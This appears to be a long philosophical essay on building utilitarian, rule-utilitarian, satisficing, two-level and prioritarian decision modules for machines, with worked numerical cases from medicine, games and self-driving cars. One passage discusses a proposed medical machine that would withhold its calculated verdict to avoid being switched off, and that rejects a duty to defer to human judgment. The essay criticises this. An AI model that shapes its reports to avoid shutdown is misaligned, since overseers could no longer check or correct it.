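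Trust matters at least as much as it does for people. If one machine breaks a promise, everybody learns something about the other 99.

Exact copying also means that machines receiving the same inputs will either all keep their promises or all break them. The designer chooses for all hundred, so even an act-utilitarian designer will compare 0 with −800 and choose the program that keeps promises. The two theories still disagree about individual machines. If a fault made one machine break its promise while the rest kept theirs, an act utilitarian would say that breaking it was better by 2, but a rule utilitarian would say that the machine acted wrongly.

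However, a program can make its copies behave differently by using serial numbers or random numbers. If each machine breaks its promise with a probability of 94%, there is about a 0.2% chance that they all do, and the average total is about +186. That is higher than the total from keeping every promise, so exact copying doesn't answer the collapse objection. The trust reply still works, because nobody who had read the program would rely on these machines.

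### A rule that depends on the menu

Berreby and colleagues define rule utilitarianism in words much as philosophers do, but their program does something else. The modeller files each available action under a rule, and the program adds up the actions' scores:

W(R) = sum of the scores of all available actions filed under R

If W(R) is negative, every action under R is impermissible. An action that isn't impermissible under any rule is permissible.

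In their medical case, the modeller classes all three treatments as "uncertain cures". The treatments' helpfulness scores add up to 20 (−5 + 5 + 20), so all three are permissible, including Alpha, which kills more patients than it cures. Suppose a fourth treatment, Delta, cures 10 patients in 100 and kills 40, but nobody has ever prescribed it or wants to.

| Available treatments | Scores | Sum | Verdict on all of them |
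| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha, Beta, Gamma | −5, 5, 20 | 20 | Permissible |
| Alpha, Beta, Gamma, Delta | −5, 5, 20, −30 | −10 | Impermissible |

Adding Delta to the list makes even Gamma impermissible, although Gamma works as well as before. Berreby and colleagues' clause permits either all the actions under a rule or none of them. This happens because very different actions are put under one rule and each is given the same weight, however often anybody would choose it, but Berreby and colleagues describe it as a feature of rule utilitarianism.

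The program also never compares one rule with another. Berreby and colleagues class rule utilitarianism among the theories that compare options and choose the best, but their clause only compares each rule's sum with zero. A closer version would forecast the results of several rival codes. Assuming that all doctors comply and patients' trust is unaffected, the forecasts for 100 patients might be:

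| Code | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Give any of the four treatments, each equally often | −2.5 |
| Give no treatment | 0 |
| Give the treatment with the highest score | 20 |

The third code wins and permits only Gamma, with or without Delta on the list. Act utilitarianism gives the same verdict, as Smart and Lyons would expect. The verdicts would differ only if the forecast included an effect that no single prescription causes, such as patients avoiding hospitals because they know that Gamma depends on organs from the patients it kills.

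The clause cannot represent effects like that, because the program simulates each action separately. In the promise case, it would score each broken promise at +2 and leave out the loss of 1,000, which isn't a consequence of any one broken promise while the others keep their promises. The rule "break your promise" would therefore pass, although it is the one that rule utilitarianism most clearly rejects.

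The program also seems to add scores incorrectly. It records the rule and the score, but not which action the score belongs to. In a logic program, stating the same fact twice adds nothing, so two actions with the same score under one rule count only once. If Delta were replaced by two treatments at −15 each, the sum should again be 20 − 15 − 15 = −10, but the published clause would apparently make it 20 − 15 = 5 and permit everything.

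Even if the addition were correct, the verdict would depend on how the modeller assigns actions to rules. Alpha passes if it shares a rule with Gamma but fails if it has its own rule. An action that the modeller forgets to assign to any rule passes automatically, however harmful it is.

Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that computer scientists may implement a faulty interpretation of an ethical theory if they don't consult a philosopher. Here the written definition is sound but the code implements it incorrectly, so a philosopher who read only the definition would have missed the error.

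### Rewards for acts, selection of policies

Reinforcement learning looks like a more natural way to build a rule utilitarian. The machine receives a reward after each act, but training selects a policy, which specifies what to do in every situation. A policy resembles a code of rules because both cover many acts.

Selecting a policy differs from selecting a code in two important ways. First, training usually changes one agent's policy while the others keep theirs or learn separately, so nothing in it represents general acceptance. Second, if a policy can distinguish all the relevant situations, the best policy picks the act with the highest expected total reward in each one. For a single learner, the collapse objection is therefore a theorem. Selecting a policy comes close to selecting a code only if many agents have to share the policy and training scores what happens when they all use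 it.

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) gave simple learning agents different moral rewards and had them play in pairs. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A selfish agent's reward is its own payoff, and a utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both payoffs. Each agent sees only the last pair of moves and learns over 10,000 rounds. The researchers repeated every pairing 100 times in three games.

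In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the volunteer's dilemma, mutual defection is the worst result for both. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is best for both, but cooperating alone is risky. The table gives the sum of both players' payoffs, which is the utilitarian agent's reward.

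| Game | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate 6, defect 5 | Cooperate 5, defect 4 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Cooperate 8, defect 7 | Cooperate 7, defect 2 |
| Stag hunt | Cooperate 10, defect 5 | Cooperate 5, defect 4 |

In these games, cooperating gives a higher total payoff whatever the other player does. In a single round, an act utilitarian would therefore cooperate, and a rule utilitarian would prefer the code "cooperate" to "defect" no matter how many people accept it. The games therefore cannot show whether an agent is an act or a rule utilitarian.

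Two utilitarian agents playing together always ended up cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent ended up exploiting the utilitarian agent in all 100 runs, earning 4 per round while the utilitarian agent earned 1. In the volunteer's dilemma, this happened in a little over half the runs. Tennant and colleagues also tried an agent whose reward penalised defecting against a player who had just cooperated, and one that earned a fixed reward for cooperating. Both achieved the same high joint payoffs as the utilitarian agent, so behaviour in these games can't distinguish utilitarians from rule-followers.

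Within a single round, a utilitarian agent has no reason to avoid being exploited, because the two players' payoffs then sum to 5, compared with 4 if it defects in return. Over many rounds, a code that punishes defection might do better. Tit for tat, for example, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a patient selfish player would get 3 per round by cooperating, compared with 4 once and 2 from then on by always defecting. If that player learned to cooperate, the sum would rise from 5 to 6 per round.

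Selfish players don't always learn this, as a later experiment with a language model showed. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a model with about two billion parameters, to play a prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat. The prompt listed the payoffs but called the moves "action1" and "action2", so that the model couldn't just repeat descriptions of the game from its training data. The model learned to defect when its reward was its own score.

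A model rewarded with the sum of both players' scores learned to cooperate, even though the prompt still asked how to achieve the highest score. The researchers also trained some models on a selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on the utilitarian reward for another 500, which partly undid the selfish strategy.

They then tested the models on four other games with new names for the moves. The utilitarian model almost always cooperated, regardless of the payoffs or the other player's last move. This worked well in some games, but the model did worst by the utilitarian standard in a game where players have to defect to get the highest joint payoff.

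The model had in a sense learned a rule, but a rule utilitarian would choose a different rule for a game in which general cooperation has worse results. Tennant and colleagues suggest that training on a game where cooperation is best taught the model a bias towards cooperating, or that the model couldn't take the other player's last move into account. They also found that swapping the meanings of the original two move names changed the model's behaviour. The reward was utilitarian, but the model apparently learned something much narrower than maximising the total.

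Training on moral reasoning may carry over better. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded a language model for agreeing with a chosen moral theory and tested it on dilemmas outside its training set. The versions trained on utilitarianism and on duty-based ethics both moved clearly towards their theory, and the duty-based score rose from 0.207 to 0.657. But the paper treats utilitarianism as a single category, so its scores can't show whether the model would keep the promise.

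A direct test of rule utilitarianism would need a game where the best act is not the one the best code requires, and a population that adopts each code in turn. Tennant and colleagues (2023) mention a society in which every agent follows the same norms, but only as an extreme case for future work.

### Reasons that everyone could act on

"What if everybody did that?" can also be a question about logic. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose that machines apply a generalisation test derived from Kant. (This is John Hooker, not the rule utilitarian Brad Hooker.) The test applies to plans of the form "if these reasons hold, do this". A plan passes if the agent can rationally believe that all of the following are possible together:

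- everyone to whom the reasons apply does the same thing
- the reasons still apply to the agent
- the agent does it too.

Their example is a person who steals a watch from a shop because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone stole for these reasons, the shop would install better security and the thief could no longer get away with it. Likewise, if every ambulance driver used the siren on every trip, emergency or not, other drivers would start to ignore it, and it might no longer clear the road.

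Rule utilitarianism would probably condemn both plans too, but because of how much harm they would do. The generalisation test uses no welfare numbers and only checks whether the agent's reasons would still hold if everybody acted on them. In the promise case, suppose an agent's reasons are that it will gain 2 and that people will go on trusting promises. If everybody acted on these reasons, trust would disappear, so the plan fails the test.

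| Value of confidence to each agent | Total if all break | Rule utilitarianism | Generalisation test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 200 − 1,000 = −800 | Keep | Keep |
| 1 | 200 − 100 = +100 | Break | Keep |

The generalisation test and rule utilitarianism can also disagree in the other direction. If people drive to work because it is more comfortable than the bus, that reason may still hold when everyone drives, even if the pollution does far more harm than the comfort is worth. The plan passes the generalisation test, but a rule utilitarian would reject it.

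The result also depends on how someone states the reasons, much as Berreby and colleagues' clause depends on how the modeller classifies the actions. Kim and colleagues limit this dependence by requiring the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the act. The thief's plan has to mention an item in a shop rather than a watch, because the thief would steal other things for the same reasons.

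Kim and colleagues have a separate utilitarian test, which requires an act to produce at least as much expected utility as any available alternative. The test compares only acts whose plans pass the generalisation test and respect other people's autonomy. An act is therefore excluded if its plan fails either condition, even if it would do far more good than any other.

Their example of the utilitarian test is a car joining a busy road. In some places drivers expect others to pull out without waiting for a gap and allow for it, while elsewhere this would cause accidents. Someone applying the test takes local expectations as facts and chooses the best act given them, as an act utilitarian would. A rule utilitarian would also have to compare the two driving customs, including the accidents that would happen while drivers learned a new one.

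## Maximising, settling for enough, and two-level reasoning

Act and rule utilitarianism both define what makes an act right. A machine also needs a decision procedure, a way of choosing what to do, which needn't resemble the definition. The philosopher R. Eugene Bales argued in 1971 that act utilitarianism could be the correct account of right action even if nobody should make decisions by calculating welfare.

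A utilitarian module can implement either one. The framework by Berreby and colleagues applies the definition. It labels acts permissible or impermissible, whether the machine or someone else performs them, and does not specify what the machine does with the labels. A care robot that looks up its next action in a table follows a procedure with no welfare numbers, but an act utilitarian might still have good reason to build it.

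Suppose the robot must respond when a patient collapses. The best response is worth 10 and the second best is worth 4. The table gives the best response 95% of the time and the second best otherwise, with no delay, so it is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7 on average. A full calculation always finds the best response, but the delay lowers the value by 1, to 9. An act-utilitarian designer should therefore use the table, even though the robot will act wrongly by the act-utilitarian standard in one case out of twenty.

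### Three tests for the same scores

The medical case, with its helpfulness scores of −5, 5 and 20, shows how much depends on the test that turns scores into labels.

| Test | Alpha (−5) | Beta (5) | Gamma (20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the maximum | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Any non-negative balance | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Anything above 10 | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
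| Anything above 25 | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

The top row is Berreby and colleagues' act-utilitarian clause, and the row below it is their "benefits versus costs" principle. They say this principle requires an act's good consequences to outweigh its bad ones, but their code forbids only negative totals, so a treatment that cured 30 patients and killed 30 would pass.

Adding 30 to every score doesn't change which treatment scores highest, but it gives all three a positive balance, so the balance test is reliable only if zero is well chosen. Under the right-to-life theory, which awards points for every patient who survives, the balance test permits all three treatments, including Alpha. A threshold depends on the size of the unit as well as the choice of zero. Multiplying every score by ten raises Beta from 5 to 50, well above a threshold of 10, so a designer who sets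 a threshold has to know how much welfare 10 points represents. HERA's utilities, for example, don't specify this.

Whether an act passes the maximum test depends on the other options. Adding a treatment that scores 25 would make Gamma impermissible under this test but wouldn't change Gamma's result under the others. But the maximum test always permits at least one option. If the only options are Alpha and a treatment that scores −30, the balance test forbids both, which gives no guidance to a machine that has to pick one. Berreby and colleagues say that tests which compare the options leave a single permissible act, but their act-utilitarian clause permits every act that ties for first place.

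### A machine that settles for enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in the 1950s to mean looking at options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Slote turned this into the view that an act can be right because its consequences are good enough. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, want medical machines to be "satisficing hedonistic act utilitarians".

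1. People have a single duty that outranks all others, which is to satisfice expected welfare.
2. Whatever duties people have, machines have too, and no others.
3. So a machine's single overriding duty is also to satisfice expected welfare.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is only as strong as they are. The first premise rests on two assumptions that Lucas and Comstock state openly, that only consequences make acts right and that only happiness is good. They don't try to prove consequentialism, and mainly say that its rivals assume things they find more doubtful, such as a divine lawgiver or a fixed human nature. They answer the objection that moral values can't be turned into numbers by saying that patients manage to rate their pain from 1 to 10, and that every ethical machine will need numbers. This is a fair reply to the Andersons, who score duties from −2 to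 +2, but it doesn't answer a designer who would rather not use numbers.

On the second premise, Lucas and Comstock consider whether machines might have an additional duty always to defer to human judgment, but reject it because human judgment is prone to prejudice. That reason is insufficient because a machine's calculations can be wrong too, and a person who can overrule them limits the damage. A utilitarian could therefore accept some duty to defer for the sake of welfare.

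The two premises also fit together badly. The usual reason for letting people do less than the best is that the best would demand too much of them. They would have to give up most of their savings and plans. A medical robot has no savings or plans to protect, so even if people may settle for enough, it doesn't follow that machines may.

#### What "satisfice" means here

Lucas and Comstock count a decision as good enough if it brings "overall gains in happiness for some without costing anyone unhappiness". This is close to requiring what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It does not set a threshold for total happiness.

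In the medical case, none of the three treatments satisfices if we judge by results, because each kills some patients. If we judge by each patient's prospects, Gamma may satisfice, because it raises every patient's expected welfare from 0.5 to 0.6 (counting death as 0, life with the disease as 0.5 and health as 1). Lucas and Comstock speak of expected welfare, which suggests the second reading, but the definition is stated only in terms of happiness gained and lost.

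Their example doesn't fit the definition either. Paul is in mild pain, and Peter will die without the same medicine. Lucas and Comstock say a doctor who follows their theory will give it to Peter without hesitation. But compared with giving it to nobody, giving it to Paul makes Paul happier and leaves Peter no worse off, since he would have died anyway, so giving it to either man satisfices. To get the right answer, the doctor has to compare how much good each option does and choose the one that does more, which is maximising. The paper ends by giving machines "only the duty to produce the greatest good", which is a different duty from the one in the argument.

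#### When more costs nothing

Lucas and Comstock's imagined machine, HedonMed, finds all the courses of action that satisfice, picks any one of them and carries it out. Suppose it has two safe painkillers that cost the same, one that would halve a patient's pain and one that would end it. Both satisfice, so HedonMed may give her the weaker one.

It's hard to see a reason for HedonMed to settle for a worse option. Lucas and Comstock point out that satisficing takes account of the burden of gathering information and calculating, but a maximiser can too. If another hour of searching would probably do more harm than good, the best policy is to stop. That burden can't justify choosing the worse of two options the machine has already found, and HedonMed doesn't even search less, because it looks for all the satisficing options before picking one. The philosopher Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that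 satisficing theories can even permit someone to prevent a better outcome, as long as the outcome that remains is good enough.

Lucas and Comstock also require the machine's decisions to have reasons that no reasonable and informed person could reject. The patient could reasonably reject the weaker painkiller, so under this requirement HedonMed should give her the stronger one. When the machine can provide more welfare without giving anything up, their theory seems no different from maximising.

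A threshold is more useful in a machine that only advises, unlike HedonMed, which makes the choice itself. If an advisory machine marks both Beta and Gamma as permissible, the patient can choose between them, whereas one that permits only the maximum has made the choice for her.

### Hare's two levels

Lucas and Comstock say that their theory is consistent with the two-level utilitarianism of R. M. Hare, who set it out in *Moral Thinking* (1981). (Hare measured welfare by preferences and they measure it by happiness, but the structure is the same.)

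At the critical level, a person has full information, unlimited time and no bias, and picks the act with the best consequences. Hare imagined an "archangel" who could always think like this. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple rules, such as keeping promises and not lying. Ordinary people are ignorant, hurried and inclined to favour themselves, so they need these rules. They can do some critical thinking when they have time, and should use it to choose good rules and decide what to do when rules conflict.

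Hare's rules are stronger than tips. According to the philosopher Gary Varner, whose reading of Hare is the one Lucas and Comstock follow, people who have absorbed the rules properly hesitate to break them even when clear critical thinking shows that breaking them would do more good. Varner compares the rules to the instrument landing system that guides a pilot who can't see the runway. Ross thought his duties were self-evident, like axioms of geometry, but Hare's rules are justified only by how well they work, so people should change them when circumstances change.

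This is still act utilitarianism, because the critical level determines which act is right.

### Which level goes first

A machine that reasons at both levels needs an order in which to use them, and HedonMed starts at the critical level. If its internal clock shows that it can't finish a calculation in time, or if it lacks information, it acts on an everyday rule. It treats the rule as a stopgap, not a precedent. The calculation continues in the background, and its result replaces the rule once it finishes.

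Lucas and Comstock describe a hospice patient deciding whether to take morphine. One relative says it will dull her mind and undermine her character, while others say the relief far outweighs these harms and that addiction hardly matters so near death. Until somebody can weigh all this, rules such as "take the medicine the doctor prescribes" favour taking the morphine. But a rule such as "avoid addictive drugs" would favour refusing it, so falling back on rules works only if the designer has also decided which rule takes priority.

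William Bauer, another philosopher, proposed the opposite order in 2018. His machine starts with a set of rules, some general and some specific to its field. It runs a "utility calculator" only if the rules don't determine what to do and it has enough time and information. It then stores the result as a new rule. Bauer offers this as an alternative to a machine that learns virtues from examples, and argues that a large enough set of ingrained rules would work much like moral character.

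Brad Hooker had objected to two-level theories for people, arguing that people would lose confidence in rules if a calculation could settle conflicts between them. Bauer replied that a machine has no confidence to lose. That is true, but the machine's users can lose confidence in its rules. A patient who knows that her robot keeps secrets only until two of its rules conflict may tell it less.

#### A case where the order decides

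In an example that Lucas and Comstock take from the Andersons, a patient named Edith refuses her medicine, and a robot has to decide whether to tell anyone. Suppose she is thinking clearly, the medicine is insulin, and the robot has the rule "if a competent patient refuses treatment, don't call the nurse".

The numbers in this example are invented. Serious illness would lower Edith's utility by 50. She has a 10% chance of it if the robot does nothing and a 1% chance if it calls the nurse. The call would also lower her utility by 3, because it would annoy her and reduce her trust in the robot.

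- Don't call: 0.10 × −50 = −5
- Call: 0.01 × −50 − 3 = −3.5

The calculation favours calling by 1.5. HedonMed has time to calculate, so it calls. Bauer's machine has a rule that fits the case, so it follows the rule without calculating and doesn't call.

Now suppose Bauer's machine has no rule about refusals. It calculates what to do, calls the nurse, and stores the rule "if a patient refuses insulin, call the nurse". The next patient who refuses is in much less danger. The chance of serious illness is 2%, and a call would cut it to 0.2%. Not calling scores −1, and calling scores −3.1.

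| | HedonMed | Bauer's machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edith, rule against calling, enough time | Call | Don't call |
| Edith, rule against calling, no time | Don't call | Don't call |
| Edith, no rule, enough time | Call | Call, and store a rule |
| Next patient, enough time | Don't call | Call |

The stored rule fails because it leaves out the degree of risk. A more careful rule would include it, but then the machine must decide which features of a case to keep, and if it keeps all of them, the rule will never apply to anybody else. Also, if Bauer's machine overestimates a risk once, the error goes into a rule and affects every later patient the rule covers, whereas HedonMed starts again with each patient.

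HedonMed's order isn't always better, though. For Edith, calling is worthwhile only if her risk of serious illness without a call is above about 6.7%. If the robot's estimate of 10% is wrong and the true risk is below that threshold, the rule was right. Hare's case for rules was partly that people make exceptions in their own favour. Machines may not do this, but their estimates can still be wrong, and a rule that hospitals have followed for decades may reflect evidence that the robot lacks.

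Lucas and Comstock expect HedonMed to agree with medical experts at first and then gradually diverge from them. They say that if it predicted a decision would seem so inhumane that everyone would want to switch it off, it would have a decisive reason not to return that decision. This follows from their theory because announcing a verdict is itself an act with consequences. But it means doctors couldn't tell whether HedonMed's stated verdict was the one it had calculated or one it had selected because they would accept it. A module that only reports its scores would be easier to check.

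*Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022) concludes that Bauer's machine and its virtue-based rival both raise serious problems, which it traces to the complicated relationship between human cognition and moral reasoning. For Bauer's machine, one such problem is the source of its initial rules. If people supply them, any flaws in people's moral thinking carry over to the machine, and it calculates only in cases those rules don't cover.

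### Can a machine compute the consequences?

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser raised a more basic objection in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). An act's effects spread to more and more people with no obvious end, so a machine that had to work them all out before acting would never act.

Later results in computer science support this, even for problems much smaller than the whole future. A machine that can perform any combination of 30 actions has more than a billion combinations to compare. If the value of a combination isn't the sum of the values of its actions, the machine may have to check every one. Prediction is also hard. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in a network of causes and effects is NP-hard in general. As far as anyone knows, this means the time needed in the worst cases grows extremely fast as the network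 gets larger. For a machine that sees only part of its surroundings and plans for an endless future, no program can find the best plan in every case, however long it runs.

Act utilitarianism may still be right about what makes acts right, since one act may have better consequences than another even if nobody can work out which. But this difficulty raises the question of what use the account is. The usual answer is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to favour one act as the other, so they cancel out in the expected total. That seems reasonable for the chance effects of leaving home a minute later. It is less convincing for a hospital's decision to adopt a new treatment, which may have large effects in one direction that nobody has thought of.

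The objection is most serious for HedonMed. Lucas and Comstock say that it doesn't end its calculations until it has taken every relevant factor into account. Taken literally, this means it would never finish a calculation, so it would always act on its stopgap rules and the critical level would never affect its actions. Settling for enough doesn't help, because their definition requires that nobody loses, and the machine would have to trace an act's effects on everyone the act might ever affect to establish that. Simon's kind of satisficing, which accepts the first option with a high enough estimated score, would take much less computation.

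HedonMed could still work with a fixed limit on how far it looks and how long it calculates. But its result would then be only an estimate, and there would have to be a reason to let that estimate replace a rule with a good record. In Edith's case, HedonMed would have to estimate how likely its 10% is to be too high by a third.

Bauer's version has less of this problem, because looking up a rule takes almost no time. Engineers must still forecast the consequences of the initial rules, but they can do that before anyone's health depends on the answer, and can test the rules on thousands of past cases. The problem returns when no rule fits. Those cases are likely to be unusual, so the machine has the least evidence for its predictions there, and Bauer's machine turns its answers into new rules. A designer could reduce the danger by making each new rule provisional until a person has reviewed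 it, and by having the machine ask for help when it has neither a rule nor the time to calculate.

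## Adding up welfare or giving priority to the worse off

A machine that calculates welfare needs a way to combine the welfare of several people, whether it starts with the calculation or with rules. Suppose a program divides home-care hours between two residents, Cora and Dev. Plan A would leave Cora with a welfare of 1 and Dev with 100. Plan B would leave them with 16 and 81.

| Rule | Formula | Plan A (1, 100) | Plan B (16, 81) | Verdict |
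| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | w₁ + … + wₙ | 101 | 97 | A |
| Average | (w₁ + … + wₙ) / n | 50.5 | 48.5 | A |
| Prioritarian sum | √w₁ + … + √wₙ | 11 | 13 | B |
| Maximin over persons | the smallest wᵢ | 1 | 16 | B |

The prioritarian sum applies a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, to each person's welfare and then adds the results. Moving from plan A to plan B lowers Dev's welfare by 19 and raises Cora's by 15, but the square root of Dev's welfare falls by only 1, while the square root of Cora's rises by 3.

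If plan B left Dev with 17 instead of 81, someone using maximin over persons would still choose it. But the sum of square roots for plan B would fall to about 8.1, so a prioritarian would switch to plan A.

### When the total and the average disagree

The total and the average can disagree only when the options change who exists or whom the module counts.

Three hospital patients have welfare levels of 90, 80 and 10. A module that averages over living patients scores the ward at 60. If the third patient dies, the average rises to 85, although the total falls from 180 to 170. Average utilitarians can avoid this result by averaging over everyone who ever lives, but a program that takes its numbers only from the list of current patients leaves out those who have died.

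The same thing can happen without a death. A delivery robot can take a quiet street, where it exposes two people to a 2% risk of injury each, or a busy one, where it exposes twenty people to a 1% risk each. The average risk is lower on the busy street, but the expected number of injuries is five times higher (0.2 against 0.04).

Maximising total welfare also leads to a well-known problem, which Parfit named the "repugnant conclusion". A trillion people with a welfare of 1 have a higher total than ten billion people with a welfare of 80, so maximising the total means choosing the huge population whose lives are barely worth living. Maximising the average avoids this, but it implies that adding miserable people to the world is an improvement if everyone already there is even more miserable. Few machines will face either choice. The dispute matters for a program that advises on fertility treatment,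 but a designer whose program only compares treatments for the same patients can ignore it.

### Priority and the value of money

Utilitarians usually favour helping the poor too, but their reason is that the same money adds more to total welfare when it goes to someone poorer. Suppose a person's welfare is the square root of their money. Three extra units raise the welfare of someone who has 1 unit from 1 to 2, but they raise the welfare of someone who has 100 units only from 10 to about 10.15.

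Priority is the further claim that a gain in welfare itself matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Suppose Cora has a disability that makes everything more expensive, so a grant would raise her welfare only from 10 to 12, while the same grant would raise Dev's from 50 to 53. Total welfare rises more if Dev gets the grant (by 3 rather than 2), but the sum of the square roots of their welfare rises more if Cora gets it (by 0.30 rather than 0.21).

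Code alone often doesn't show which view a programmer had in mind. A module that adds up the logarithms of people's incomes is utilitarian if the logarithm estimates how much welfare an income brings, but prioritarian if the programmer treats income as welfare and uses the logarithm to favour the worse off. A programmer who believes that extra income adds less welfare the richer someone is, and also that the worse off should get priority, should apply one concave function to convert income into welfare and a second to that welfare.

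### Levels and a zero

We now add 200 to every welfare level in the first case. The table also includes the product of the two levels, which economists call Nash welfare. Multiplying the levels gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms, so it is another way to favour the worse off.

| Rule | Plan A (201, 300) | Plan B (216, 281) | Verdict | Verdict before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
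| Total | 501 | 497 | A | A |
| Sum of square roots | 31.50 | 31.46 | A | B |
| Product | 60,300 | 60,696 | B | B |
| Maximin over persons | 201 | 216 | B | B |

The square-root verdict switches back to plan A once the added amount passes about 127. The product verdict also switches, but only above 299, while the total verdict never changes.

If Cora and Dev really are 200 better off, the change in verdict makes sense, because neither is then badly off and giving priority to the worse off makes little difference. But if somebody has just relabelled the scale, as when a thermometer changes from Celsius to kelvin, nobody's life is any different and the verdict shouldn't change. A prioritarian who uses square roots therefore has to say what a welfare of zero means, for example a life no better than no life at all. The zero matters for total welfare only when the number of people can change,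 because it then determines which additional lives count as good. Maximin over persons doesn't require a zero, but it does require comparisons of who is worse off than whom.

Some concave functions give the same verdicts wherever the zero is set. If a module adds up −e^(−w/50), adding 200 to everyone's welfare changes no verdict. But the verdicts then depend on the unit. This function ranks plan B higher on the original numbers, and plan A higher if somebody divides every number by ten.

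A module that records only changes in welfare can't give priority to the worse off. Moving from plan A to plan B changes Cora's welfare by +15 and Dev's by −19, with or without the extra 200, so the module can't distinguish the two situations. Jeremy records only how an action will feel to each person, and HERA's models contain no people. Taking square roots of the gains wouldn't help, because it would favour several small gains over one larger gain, however badly off the person with the larger gain was. A prioritarian module needs each person's level of welfare and, for functions like the square root, a meaningful zero point on the welfare scale.

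### Is it still utilitarianism?

Parfit named the "priority view" in a lecture in the 1990s. As in utilitarianism, only welfare matters, the result is a sum, and swapping Cora's welfare level with Dev's makes no difference (anonymity). For these reasons, some economists treat it as a generalised form of utilitarianism.

Others deny this because utilitarians hold that a gain of 15 is equally good whoever receives it, while a prioritarian thinks it is better if Cora receives it. The difference matters because impartiality between equal gains is most of what utilitarians mean by counting everyone equally. A designer who takes square roots should call the module prioritarian, if only because a customer who reads "utilitarian" will expect plan A.

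Priority also differs from equality. An egalitarian thinks it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others, and so has a reason to make Dev worse off even when this helps nobody. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. It doesn't apply to a prioritarian sum, which always falls if someone loses and nobody gains.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published his theorem about adding up utilities in 1955. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models from the choices of users who disagree, states it with these premises:

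- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The preferences of society as a whole satisfy them too, and treat everyone symmetrically.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent between them.

It follows that society must rank lotteries by the sum of individual utilities, once these are on a common scale. The paper uses this result to justify a reward model that adds up users' utilities, but notes that its utilities are for outcomes that are certain, while the theorem's are for lotteries.

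A prioritarian can accept every premise but deny that these utilities measure welfare, since they only represent choices among lotteries. If everybody is cautious enough that their utility is the square root of their welfare, adding utilities gives the prioritarian sum. But this makes priority depend on people's attitudes to risks to their own welfare. If they stopped being cautious, the case for helping Cora would disappear, which prioritarians don't believe.

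If utility does measure welfare, the prioritarian has to reject a premise. Suppose Cora and Dev can each have 50 for certain, or can toss a coin that gives one of them 100 and the other 0. Each expects 50 either way, so both are indifferent, and the third premise requires society to be indifferent too. But a module that adds up the square roots of their welfare scores the certain option at 14.1 and the coin toss at 10, whichever way the coin lands. It would still score the certain option higher if the certain amount fell to 30 each, although both would then prefer to toss.

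Utilitarians ask for whose sake the module is refusing, since it overrules everyone concerned. Prioritarians can answer that one of the two people will end up with nothing, and that we can care about that person without knowing who it will be. They can also keep the third premise by applying the square root to each person's expected welfare, but then society's preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. The theorem doesn't refute prioritarianism, but it shows that every version has to give up something that looks reasonable.

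### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be. He argued for making the worst-off group as well off as possible. Rawls was writing about social institutions and measured people's positions by things like income and liberties. Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) applied the idea to car crashes.

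The algorithm estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, finds the lowest probability for each action, and picks the action whose lowest probability is highest. The worst case here is the person least likely to survive. The blog post *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example in which four pedestrians stumble into the road. The car can either slow down and still hit them or swerve into a wall.

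| | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Expected survivors | Sum of square roots | Lowest chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.19 | 1.89 | 0.05 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.97 | 4.08 | 0.01 |

Leben's algorithm slows the car down, whereas a utilitarian who counts survivors would swerve, and so would a prioritarian who takes square roots of the survival chances. The number of pedestrians makes no difference to the algorithm, so the car would also drive into a hundred of them. Yet tiny changes in the estimates can reverse the decision. If the passenger had a 0.05 chance of surviving the wall and the pedestrians had a 0.01 chance of surviving a collision, the car would swerve. Crash statistics are not precise enough to support a decision that depends on such a small difference.

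Leben justifies maximin by arguing that self-interested people would agree to it from behind the veil. Harsanyi had argued against Rawls that a person with an equal chance of being anybody would want the highest average. In this example, such a person would have a 24% chance of surviving if the car slows down and a 79% chance if it swerves. It's hard to see why a self-interested person would prefer the 24% chance. Leben can reply that the veil should be "thick", hiding even the information people would need to assign themselves a probability. That is easier to accept when people are designing a whole society than when the car's sensors have just detected five people.

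Leben also points out that any moral rule gives counterintuitive results somewhere if a machine follows it consistently. He is probably right, but these results arise in the standard example. Geoff Keeling rejected Leben's answer in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Leben went on to defend the maximin principle in *Ethics for Robots*, where he argues that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that engineers should look for the best solution to it.

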